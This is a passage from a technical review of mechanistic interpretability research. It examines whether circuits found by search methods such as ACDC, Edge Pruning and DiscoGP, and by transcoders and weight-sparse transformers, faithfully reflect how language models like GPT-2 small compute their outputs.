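The wiring may explain this. Two of an attention head's three inputs determine which tokens it attends to, and the third, the value input, determines what it copies from them. The chain includes only the value input. With the other two set to zero, the head cannot tell one position from another, so it should attend to every token equally. It would then suppress "John" twice, because that name occurs twice, and "Mary" once, leaving "Mary" ahead. If this is right, the three-edge circuit solves IOI by a method that the full model does not use, with a head that has the opposite effect in the full model. Measuring where the isolated head attends would test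 this.

Chen and colleagues also removed the three edges from the otherwise intact model:

| Edges removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single edge is necessary, but removing any two makes the model fail. A broken chain cannot explain this, because removing one edge would already break the chain. The edges must also affect the behaviour through other routes in the model. The damaged model's accuracy is 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it tends to rank the wrong name higher.

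In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues prevented DiscoGP from using the three edges, and it could not find an IOI circuit with accuracy above 80%. It succeeded only after they split the prompts by word order and searched each half separately. They conclude that no component is indispensable once the task is broken down in this way.

However, splitting the prompts changes the task. The answer is always the first name in the sentence in one half, and always the second name in the other. A circuit for the second half could score 100% by copying the second name, without detecting that any name repeats. The circuits for the two halves may therefore solve two easier problems. For IOI as a whole, there is evidence that DiscoGP needed at least some of these edges.

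### A theorem about coincidences

Chen and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect many circuits, based on the same sums of subsets that make masks on random networks work. They treat each part that a circuit keeps as adding a fixed amount to the output scores:

circuit's scores ≈ reference scores + sum of the kept parts' contributions

The next step of the proof is a counting argument that divides the range of possible scores into bins of width δ. If there are more circuits of a given size than bins, at least two circuits must fall in the same bin, so their scores differ by at most δ. If there are far more circuits than bins, some circuits in the same bin must also have few parts in common. The last step uses the model's margin, which is the gap between its top score and the next one. If two circuits' scores all lie within half this margin of the model's scores, both circuits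 will give the same answers as the model.

The proof simplifies by leaving out the step that rescales the residual stream and by assuming that contributions still add up in a straightforward way when most of the model is missing. It also needs the model to have a clear margin on every prompt. A bigger gap is that the counting only shows that two circuits resemble each other, and two circuits that fail in the same way would also share a bin. The proof separately assumes that the circuits resemble the full model, and their faithfulness depends on that assumption.

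The theorem also doesn't guarantee that GPT-2 small has many IOI circuits. Its proof uses one switch for each head or MLP block, so GPT-2 small has 156 switches and about 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits. The number of bins multiplies with every score that has to match. If no part can change a score by more than δ, circuits with 78 parts need up to 157 bins per score, and the bins outnumber those circuits once more than 20 scores have to match. A normal test set has hundreds of prompts, with at least one score for each. The evidence that GPT-2 small has many IOI circuits therefore comes from the searches.

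### Stricter targets leave fewer circuits

The same reasoning predicts that circuits should become more alike when they have to match more of the model's output. Chen and colleagues' results with Edge Pruning fit this prediction. They ran it on IOI with two different targets. One rewarded the circuit only for the correct answer, and the other for matching the full model's probabilities for every possible next token:

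| Target | Average edges | Accuracy | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Lowest overlap between two circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 320 | 98.7% | 35 | 644 | 6% |
| All next-token probabilities | 499 | 97.0% | 226 | 787 | 34% |

Chen and colleagues regard the second result as misleading. They think the circuits agree because matching every probability forces the search to keep edges that have little to do with IOI. That objection is fair if the goal is to find which parts can tell the two names apart. But matching every probability is the better target for explaining how GPT-2 small produces its actual output, and it removes much of the disagreement between circuits. Even then, some pairs of circuits share only a third of their edges.

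Most of Chen and colleagues' results use the weaker measure, in which a circuit succeeds if it ranks "Mary" above "John", even if it ranks "the" above both.

Replacing the removed edges with zeros also makes the circuits vary more. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times with the same threshold, changing only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. With corrupted values on the removed edges, 174 of the 608 edges used in any run appeared in every run. With zeros, 302 of 6,951 did. The circuits found with zeros were about six times larger and overlapped much less. But zeros cannot be the whole reason for the variety, because Edge Pruning uses corrupted values and its circuits still overlapped by only 6%.

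### Different circuits, same computation

Low overlap between two circuits does not show that they work differently. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a task that requires the same steps on every prompt. Each prompt is a sequence of random words. Five words come first, followed by a target word and ten unrelated words, and then the first five words again. The model has to continue with the target word.

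They varied only how common the words were. Four sets of prompts used words from different frequency bands, and a fifth mixed the bands in proportion to how often each word occurs in ordinary text. They used three fresh datasets for each of the five sets and ran ACDC on every dataset with each of five Pythia models, for 75 runs in total.

The circuits at first seemed specialised. In the largest model, which has 1.4 billion weights, circuits for different word-frequency bands overlapped by 36.6% on average. Circuits for rarer words were larger and worked better on other bands. They scored 92.1% on common words, while circuits for common words scored 71.7% on rarer ones.

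However, two circuits from the same band overlapped by only 38.5% on average, so most of the variation was unrelated to word frequency. Bayat Makou and colleagues then added the edges found only in one band's circuits to the edges common to all the bands. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the band the edges came from and by 73.3 points on the others, so edges that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by one point.

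There was also a shared core, but it depended on the definition of "shared". Edges found with at least three of the five sets of prompts recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all four models above 70 million weights. Edges found with all five sets recovered 67% of the circuits' accuracy in the 160-million-weight model and only 14% in the largest.

The edges common to all five sets include most of a copying method that earlier researchers had described. One head records, at each token, the token before it. A later head, called an induction head, uses this record to find where the current token appeared earlier, and copies the token that followed it. In the one-billion model, every head that Bayat Makou and colleagues labelled as an induction head belonged to this strict core. The strict core fails in large models despite containing these heads, probably because each search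 keeps a different selection of the other connections the heads need.

A further experiment ran the full model on a prompt with words from one band, stored its internal state at the last position, and inserted that state into a run on a prompt from another band. In the four larger models, the output followed the inserted state at least 94% of the time, and the rate was almost the same when both prompts came from the same band. This is better evidence about the intact model than any comparison of circuits, because no part of the model was removed.

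### Could the tests have found a real difference?

These results would mean little if the tests could not detect two different mechanisms, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built models that had two. They trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token determines which rule the model has to follow. Under one rule, it has to copy an answer from earlier in the prompt, and under the other, it has to ignore the prompt and give an answer it memorised in training.

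Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on the attention heads after the first layer and that memorised answers depended on the MLP blocks after the first layer. Bayat Makou and colleagues then ran the same search and comparisons on these six models as on Pythia:

| | Word frequency, largest Pythia model | Two rules, small transformers |
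|---|---|---|
| Overlap, same condition | 38.5% | 78.9% |
| Overlap, different conditions | 36.6% | 21.1% |
| Benefit of condition-specific edges elsewhere, as a share of their benefit at home | 97% | −6% |

The last row separates the two cases most clearly, because edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. An overlap of 37% or 21% would be hard to interpret without this comparison, because two circuits for the same task in the largest Pythia model overlap less than half as much as two circuits for the same rule in the small transformers.

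The small transformers were built to have two separate routes, but a pretrained model might have two mechanisms that are harder to tell apart. Each circuit also includes or excludes an edge at all token positions at once. If the model used the same edge at different positions for rare and common words, these tests could miss the difference. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the main comparisons on subject-verb agreement and again found that circuits with different edges worked across frequency bands, but the circuits for rarer words were no longer consistently larger.

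In the largest model, the strict core, meaning the edges common to all five sets, had an accuracy of about 12%. Keeping every outgoing edge of the core's nodes raised that by 85 percentage points. A researcher who used only this looser test would conclude that the common edges were enough, and would not notice how much the searches disagreed about the rest.

### What low overlap leaves open

Chen and colleagues agree with Bayat Makou and colleagues that the circuit found by one search is not the only one for a task. Chen and colleagues describe the alternatives as competing mechanisms within the same model, while Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that their circuits are different samples of a single computation.

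Both descriptions can fit the same overlap. Suppose, for example, that a computation has five steps and the model has two interchangeable parts for each. A circuit needs only one part per step, so there are 32 possible circuits, each with four connections between its steps. Two circuits chosen at random share one connection on average, which is one of the seven in the two circuits combined, or about 14%. Two circuits that use different parts at every step share none. All 32 circuits carry out the same five steps, and the full model uses all ten parts.

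Chen and colleagues measured overlap and accuracy, which cannot distinguish this case from one with several different methods. They did not swap internal states between circuits or test whether one circuit's edges could replace another's. Their 11 common edges also cannot rule out a larger core shared by most of the circuits, because the strict core in the largest Pythia model failed too, after only five sets of prompts.

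Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish three possible reasons why searches return different circuits. The search may be unstable, several subnetworks may be equally valid, or the model may contain several independent pathways. They say their results directly support the first two but do not establish the third. Removing a circuit from the full model reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of their 75 cases, and to less than 0.5% in the others. An independent second pathway should have kept working. Researchers would have to ablate several circuits separately and together to show that such a pathway exists.

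Circuits for one task sometimes fail to replace each other. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), researchers found a separate circuit for each of several variants of a task and tested it on the other variants. All three models they studied had pairs of IOI variants where neither variant's circuit worked on the other's prompts. The researchers take this as strong evidence that the model uses different mechanisms for the two variants.

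But a circuit can also fail to transfer because of the prompts used to find it. If the answer always comes second in those prompts, the search may remove the parts that find the answer when it comes first. A circuit without those parts will fail when the order changes, even if the full model runs the same steps on both kinds of prompt.

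## Matching outputs by different steps, and failures on other inputs

A subnetwork can match the full model on every test prompt and still compute the answer by different steps. The formulas 2x and x² agree when x is 0 or 2, so someone who tried only those two values could not tell them apart, but at x = 3 they give 6 and 9. A circuit that follows different steps from the model's may likewise disagree with it on some prompts, either outside the test set or among its rarer cases.

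### The worst prompts in an ordinary test set

An average score can hide such prompts, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, 2024) looked for the worst ones. They tested three published circuits: the IOI circuit, the "greater-than" circuit that completes two-digit years, and a "docstring" circuit that names the next parameter in a Python function's documentation. For each task they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, ran the circuit on all million pairs with resample ablation, and ranked the pairs by the KL divergence of the circuit's output from the full model's.

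Earlier researchers had matched each corrupted prompt to its clean one. In IOI, for example, the two shared a place and an object and differed only in the names. In their main test, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso dropped this restriction, so a clean prompt about a basketball could receive values from a prompt about a drink. They also ran the matched version:

| Circuit | Matched: mean | Matched: 99th percentile | Matched: worst | Mixed: mean | Mixed: worst |
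|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 2.09 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 | 3.91 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 | 5.15 | 14.64 |

The greater-than circuit gave the same top answer as the model even on its ten worst mixed pairs. The other two circuits failed on ordinary inputs, even with matched corruptions. In one IOI prompt, Brandon and Rachel "had a lot of fun at the store" and Rachel then gave someone a basketball. The model's top answer was "Brandon", but the circuit chose "Rachel" by a wide margin. In all ten of the worst matched IOI pairs listed, the circuit picked the repeated name, which is the mistake the IOI mechanism is supposed to prevent. All ten also use the "had a lot of fun" wording, so the problem may be how the circuit handles that one template.

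The results from mixed pairs are harder to interpret. Six of the ten worst IOI pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that parts outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. If so, the circuit omits something the model uses. They defend the mixing by arguing that changing the place or the object should not matter, since Wang and colleagues' account of IOI mentions neither. But the mean divergence was almost nine times higher with mixed pairs, so the removed parts had been supplying context that the circuit relied on. Whether this counts against the circuit depends on whether tracking that context is part of the task.

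A test can also be too harsh, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) argues that this happens when an explanation must survive every possible ablation. In some theoretical models, a network holds more circuits than it has neurons, and the circuits not in use on a given input each add a little noise, some positive and some negative. An adversary free to choose what to remove could delete all the circuits that add negative noise and keep all those that add positive noise. The output would then change even though none of the deleted circuits was in use on that input. This objection applies more to the mixed pairs than to the matched ones, which use the kind of ablation that the circuits were designed for.

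Searching a random sample can also understate the worst case, because it finds only the worst pair in the sample. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough for the sample's 99.5th percentile to be an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% confidence. This guarantee does not cover the worst 1% of cases or any prompt that the templates cannot produce, and their IOI templates had only eight objects.

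### A circuit that does better than the model

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, chose their prompts with the circuit's supposed method in mind. Like Wang and colleagues, they inserted a sentence that repeats "Mary", in this case "Mary was happy", but they tested the circuit on it as well as the full model. In a second version they also added "Mary sat on a bench", so that "Mary" occurs three times. The table gives the average logit difference in favour of "Mary":

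| Extra sentences about Mary | Full model | 26-head circuit | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| One | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Two | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

With one extra sentence, both names occur twice, so a circuit that discards the repeated name would have no basis for choosing between them. With two extra sentences, the circuit still chose "Mary" almost every time, while the full model's confidence fell. Nainani and colleagues had expected the circuit to suppress "Mary", the more frequent name, and answer "John".

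The explanation lies in how researchers test the circuit. Several of its heads detect repeated names, and Wang and colleagues' circuit lets these heads receive information only from the position of the second "John". Other positions matter little to these heads on ordinary IOI prompts, so the test replaces the information from those positions with averages. On the new prompts, the heads therefore never receive the evidence that "Mary" repeats too. In the full model, head 8.6, which helps steer the model away from the repeated name, attends about equally to the second "Mary" and the second "John". In the isolated circuit, it attends to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary".

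The circuit therefore suppresses the name at a position the researchers chose, while the full model has to work out which name to suppress. The two procedures always give the same answer on ordinary IOI prompts. Nainani and colleagues call the circuit's procedure "S2 Hacking" and describe it as a by-product of the ablation.

They then searched for circuits on the new prompts with Wang and colleagues' method and found that the same 26 heads were enough. The original circuit has 110 edges by their count, and adding 10 edges for each extra mention of "Mary" brought the circuit's logit difference down to a little over three quarters of the model's. They conclude that the IOI circuit generalises surprisingly well, because the model reuses all of its parts. That conclusion is reasonable for the heads, but the original circuit's high scores on the new prompts do not support it, because they arose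 from the circuit lacking edges that the full model uses.

Later experiments in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* varied prompts on a larger scale, using 136 pairs of task variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant; in 86, only one circuit did, and in 7, neither did. One task lists objects and the boxes they are in, then asks what a certain box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first object recovered 93% of the model's performance on those questions, but 27% on questions about the eighth.

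Searching on more varied prompts does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, researchers also ran a search on an equal mixture of box questions and addition problems, using Llama 3.1 8B:

| Circuit found on | Score on addition | Score on box questions |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 92% | −17% |
| Box questions | 12% | 60% |
| Mixture of both | 92% | 70% |

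The last circuit scores well on both tasks, but 98% of its edges come from one or both of the other two circuits. So a single circuit with a high score can be two mechanisms joined together. The same could happen within one task if the model handles some prompts differently from others. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) gives evidence of this for IOI, where circuits traced one prompt at a time fall into groups by prompt format. When the answer is the second of the two names, four heads mark it as the second item in a parallel pair, a signal that is not part of the IOI rule.

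### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers also simplify the parts they keep, for example by reducing an attention head's vectors to few enough dimensions to plot. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model simplified this way still predicts what the original will do. They trained small two-layer transformers on 200,000 strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to ten levels deep. To choose the right closing bracket, a model must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket, a step performed mainly by the attention head in the second layer.

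Friedman and colleagues compressed the vectors that this head compares, keeping the few dimensions that varied most across 1,000 training strings. With four dimensions, the simplified model matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on familiar arrangements of brackets. On unfamiliar arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. On strings nested more than ten deep, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified model with eight dimensions failed at depths 11 and 12, where the original mostly succeeded. The compressed vectors seem to keep coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lose finer details that the model needs on harder strings.

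Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. The head spreads its attention over several brackets, and Friedman and colleagues made it attend only to the highest-scoring one. This version matched the original on unfamiliar arrangements of ordinary depth but slightly outperformed it on more deeply nested strings. Someone who relied on it after the first test would have overestimated the model on the deeper strings.

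They found similar gaps when they tested four-layer models, trained to predict the next character of Java code, on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest gap came from one head that appears to copy names from earlier in the code. After they compressed it, the model's predictions of repeated names agreed with the original's 75% of the time in Java and as little as 61% in the other languages. Java with deeper nesting showed no clear gap, so not every change of input exposes a simplification.

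One response is to discard whatever depends too closely on the sample. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run a circuit search many times, each time on a random subset of the examples, and keep only the parts that nearly every run selects. If each run drops an example with probability p and a part must appear in more than a share τ of the runs, the choice of that part provably survives any r edits to the dataset, where

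r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, for instance, a researcher could add, remove or replace any five examples without changing which parts are certified. The guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, because the method estimates the shares from a finite number of runs. On unusual photographs, such as crocodiles in unfamiliar settings, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons.

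Many parts of ordinary circuits therefore reflect the particular examples used in the search. But Anani and colleagues' guarantee covers which parts the search selects, so a search that consistently misrepresents the model's steps would still satisfy it. Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of agreement. The IOI circuit was more accurate than GPT-2 small on the altered prompts because it worked differently.

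### How a sparsity penalty shortens a chain of steps

Circuits made of learned features carry a further risk, because the features belong to a second network. A transcoder is a network trained to predict an MLP block's output from its input, using a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute directly to the outputs of later blocks. Researchers replace the MLP blocks with transcoders and trace circuits through the features, assuming that the features take the same steps as the blocks.

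*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a 2026 paper, describes a case where they do not. The researchers built a tiny network by hand, so that they knew its steps. It has four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The answer is 1 only if a differs from b and c differs from d. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves others alone:

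first layer: e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

second layer: i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a is 1 and b is −1, then e is 1. If a is −1 and b is 1, then f is 1. If a and b are equal, e and f are both 0. The values g and h do the same for c and d. The second layer therefore counts the pairs that differ and subtracts one, so i is 1 only when both pairs differ.

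A transcoder that copied these steps would have four features in the first layer and one in the second. On the input a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1, three of them would be active: e, g and i. A cross-layer transcoder can get the same result with a single feature:

t = ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

This is 1 on that input and 0 on the other fifteen. When active, it writes 1 to e, g and i all at once. Twelve features of this kind, one for each input on which at least one pair differs, reproduce the outputs of both layers on all sixteen inputs. They form a lookup table, and the penalty on active features favours it:

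| | Copy of the network's steps | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|
| Active features when both pairs differ (4 inputs) | 3 | 1 |
| Active features when one pair differs (8 inputs) | 1 | 1 |
| Active features when neither differs (4 inputs) | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Features in the second layer | 1 | 0 |

The trained cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's outputs perfectly using a more compact table of eight features, all in the first layer. In a circuit traced through it, the inputs produce i directly, with no contribution from e, f, g or h. But in the real network, erasing those four values before the second layer makes i zero on every input.

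Some transcoders are trained with a penalty that depends on how strongly a feature writes as well as whether it is active, but this penalty also favours the shortcut. It is usually the Euclidean length of the whole list of numbers that the feature writes. For t, which writes three 1s, that is √3, or about 1.7. Two separate features, one writing to e and g and the other to i, would have a total penalty of √2 + 1, or about 2.4. Penalising t separately for what it writes to each layer would raise its penalty to 2.4 as well, so the shortcut would no longer have an advantage.

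In the earlier example of six components that add to a margin, the penalty on size led the search to keep the wrong parts. Here the penalty changes the form of the explanation from a chain of two steps to a sum of single steps. Comparing outputs on the sixteen permitted inputs cannot reveal this change, because the table is correct on all of them, including the intermediate values. An input outside that set can reveal it, such as a = 2, b = −1, c = 1 and d = 1. The network then computes e = 2 and i = 1, although c and d are equal, while the twelve-feature table gives e = 2 and i = 0.

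Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, found the same pressure within a single layer, which takes the absolute value of each input number separately. Olah trained a transcoder on random inputs, but made one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 elsewhere, recur about 5% of the time. The transcoder developed a feature for that input alone, so it handles the input with one active feature instead of three, while the original layer treats it like any other input. Such features appeared only when the data contained repetition and the training rewarded sparsity.

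The real layer and the memorised feature respond differently to a small change in the repeated input. If the second number falls from 1 to 0.9, only the second output of the real layer changes, whereas the memorised feature weakens and contributes less to all three outputs. Olah added a penalty for responding to small changes differently from the original layer, and this removed the memorised feature. Olah describes these results as very preliminary and expects that large models, whose features overlap, will not match perfectly on this measure.

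The evidence from language models is weaker. The researchers behind the Boolean example traced how Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, completes a passage from a standard software licence with the word "sell". Single-layer transcoders showed general features for present-tense verbs working alongside features for words about selling. The cross-layer transcoder showed something closer to direct recall of the licence. The two accounts imply different behaviour on a newly written licence, but either could be right about the original, since the model may well have memorised such a common text.

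### Which inputs are informative

An input can distinguish two candidate mechanisms only if they would produce different outputs for it. Changing the names in an IOI prompt enlarges the test set but doesn't help decide whether the circuit detects repetition or relies on position, because both methods give the same answer whatever the names are. Even one sentence that repeats the other name helps, because the two methods then give different answers. To find such inputs, a researcher needs at least one alternative mechanism for comparison and must describe the proposed steps precisely enough to work out their output in a new case.

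Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) applied this principle in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* by training 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of brackets is valid. In the training data, every string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property. A model could therefore learn either to count brackets or to check the nesting, and all 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on strings of the same kind. The test strings had equal numbers of each bracket but in the wrong order, such as "())(". A model that counts accepts these, while one that checks the nesting rejects them. The models fell into distinct groups, some accepting nearly all the test strings and others rejecting most of them.

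A third group judged the test strings by their first bracket alone. These models could not have been using that rule on ordinary strings, where it would be right only 75% of the time. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from an early stage of training and that the models normally suppress it. So when a circuit and the model disagree on unfamiliar inputs, the circuit may never have described the model correctly, or it may have done so on the original inputs and the model may do something else on the new ones.

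The same ablation can also have different effects on different inputs. Li and colleagues forced every attention head to spread its attention evenly. This lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6% on average but had large effects on the test strings. The two effects were weakly correlated across models (0.24). A researcher who ran the ablation only on ordinary strings would have concluded that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

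No choice of inputs can distinguish mechanisms that always produce the same outputs. Olah gives the example of sorting algorithms, which all return the same sorted list but move the items in different orders. To tell such mechanisms apart, researchers have to examine the intermediate values, or change those values and observe the effect.

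## Models trained to have few weights

The intermediate values of an ordinary network are hard to interpret because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons. A subnetwork taken from such a model still contains these mixed neurons. Some researchers therefore force almost all of the model's weights to zero during training, instead of changing how they search for subnetworks. This leaves each neuron with a few connections that a person can follow.

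### One weight in a thousand

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

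The nodes in these models are much smaller than heads and MLP blocks. A node is a single neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one number that a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. An edge is a single nonzero weight.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

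For each task, they learned a mask over nodes by minimising the task loss plus a penalty on circuit size. They fixed each removed node at its average value over the whole training text. An average over all kinds of Python code carries little information about any one task, so the circuit has to do more than in Wang and colleagues' IOI test, which used averages over prompts of the same form. They aimed for a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

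Gao and colleagues then compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicts Python equally well. At any given task loss, the circuits in the sparse model had on average about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in the dense model. When they ablated each circuit and left the rest of the model running, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits pass a test of necessity as well as sufficiency.

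However, Gao and colleagues had a lot of freedom in the search. They retuned its settings for every model and task, with 256 pruning runs each time. After pruning, they also rescaled and shifted the circuit's output scores to improve the fit, and they say it is unclear whether this adjustment is principled.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable systems. They improved both a model's predictions and its circuits by making it wider while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed, but they have not managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez and colleagues list unstable training as a further limitation.

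### Closing a string

The string-closing circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough for Gao and colleagues to draw all of them. Suppose the code opens a string with a double quotation mark, and the model must now close it:

1. At the opening mark, two neurons in the first MLP block respond. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
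2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron to decide where to look, so the last token attends to the opening mark.
3. The head copies the second neuron's value from there to the last position. A positive value raises the score of a double mark, and a negative value raises the score of a single one.

This account treats the last token's query, the signal used to look for other tokens, as a constant. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the query at one value across all the training text. The loss rose by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. A constant therefore preserves more than four fifths of the query's benefit, on ordinary code as well as on the task.

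The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, only 9 of which belong to the circuit. Some of the circuit's nodes keep a single meaning across the training text, but others do not.

### A bracket counter and its predicted failures

In another task, the model has to close a list with one bracket if the list is flat and with two if it is nested. Gao and colleagues found that one attention head looks at all earlier tokens equally and averages a signal that is present only at opening brackets. Apart from a constant factor, it computes

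depth signal = opening brackets so far / tokens so far

A second head compares this signal with a threshold, and the model writes two brackets if the signal is above it. The method has an obvious weakness, because the signal depends on the number of tokens as well as on the number of brackets. With a threshold of 0.15 and invented counts, it gives:

| Code before the closing bracket | Opening brackets | Tokens | Signal | Brackets written |
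|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | one |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | two |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | one (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | two (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced both. The failure on long lists also appeared in the unpruned model, where it closely tracked the size of the depth signal. This is much better evidence than a faithfulness score, because the prediction was about the unpruned model on inputs not used in the search for the circuit.

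Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, and Gao and colleagues conclude that the failure is not peculiar to sparse training. But nobody had traced how the dense models count brackets, so either they also take an average or long lists are hard for several methods. The failure alone is therefore not enough to show that a model is averaging. We can link it to this circuit because it matches the depth signal.

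The published diagram of the bracket counter, with 7 nodes and 4 edges, is a simplification. Its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues left out a further 11 attention channels and 48 neurons. Some of the omitted channels form a second stage that amplifies the depth signal, so they scaled up the first stage to compensate for removing it. To test whether the second stage was redundant, they replaced its output with a scaled copy of the first stage's. This raised the loss by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the output to zero. They warn that rescaling can hide superposition if researchers use it freely.

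The researchers studied three circuits in this detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. For the other tasks, the evidence consists of circuit size and the two ablation tests.

### What averages can hide

Gao and colleagues say that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness and that their circuits would not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test. Causal scrubbing requires, among other things, that a supposedly irrelevant node can take any value it has on real text without changing the result, whereas mean ablation only fixes the node at its average. In early experiments, they found the stricter requirement much harder to meet.

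It also requires that two values with the same meaning be interchangeable. One test of this limited every node in a circuit to two values, one for on and one for off. Many circuits still worked, but not all. Some nodes in the bracket counter take three meaningful values, one each for text outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested list.

They defend mean ablation mainly by arguing that pushing a network into an unusual state should hurt its performance much more often than help it. That is plausible when researchers remove nodes at random. But a search tries many masks and keeps those that score well, so it will tend to find the rare unusual states that help.

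Their second argument is that activation patching would be worse, since it misses whatever the two prompts have in common. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching misses the part of the circuit that copies the name. Replacing activations with their average over all the training text removes the name, so the circuit has to include the part that copies it.

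### A replication with a nonsense task

In February 2026 Drori, a researcher in a fellowship programme run by Anthropic, repeated the experiment and then examined whether the search had found the model's real steps. Drori trained sparse and dense models on short, simple stories and used three tasks:

| Task | Example | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | when Rita went home, | she |
| Simplified IOI | when Leo was at the store, Mia urged | him |
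| Question mark | a short sentence without its final mark | ? or a full stop |

Drori mostly reproduced the main result. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less pronounced. Drori measured circuit size in nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues had counted edges. The circuits also looked interpretable, with nodes that seemed to track the gender of a name or detect a question.

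Drori then changed the pronoun task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Nothing in the stories would teach a model this rule. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed it with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for the right word. The original task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

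The results from masks on random networks show why this kind of control is needed, and its result is mixed. The nonsense rule took three times as many nodes, which suggests that the trained model already contained more of the real computation. But 30 nodes is still very few. In a model with 20,000 nodes, for example, specifying which 30 to keep takes about 320 bits, less than half the number needed to specify ACDC's 68 edges for two-digit years. A small mask can evidently make trained parts follow a rule that the model never learned. However, the nonsense task uses the same information about gender as the real one, so the search only had to link gender to the two arbitrary words. A rule with no such overlap might need a much larger mask.

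### Parts that change their jobs

Drori also compared what the circuits' nodes do in the pruned and the original model. One pronoun circuit relies on a single attention head. In the original model, this head attends mostly to the name at the last token, and this is an essential step. In the circuit, the head attends to every token equally, because the search removed all the nodes that determine its attention pattern. The circuit still works because the nodes it kept for copying respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so averaging over the whole sentence gives almost the same information as attending to the name.

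Other nodes changed their meaning:

| Node found in | In the pruned model | In the original model |
|---|---|---|
| IOI circuit, first layer | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| IOI circuit, second layer | At the last token, signals the gender of the first name | At the last token, does not depend on the first name |
| Question circuit, second layer | Separates questions from other sentences | Does not separate them |

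These are counterexamples to the claim that parts function the same way in the full model as they do alone. Calling the last node a question detector is correct only when most of the network's parts are switched off.

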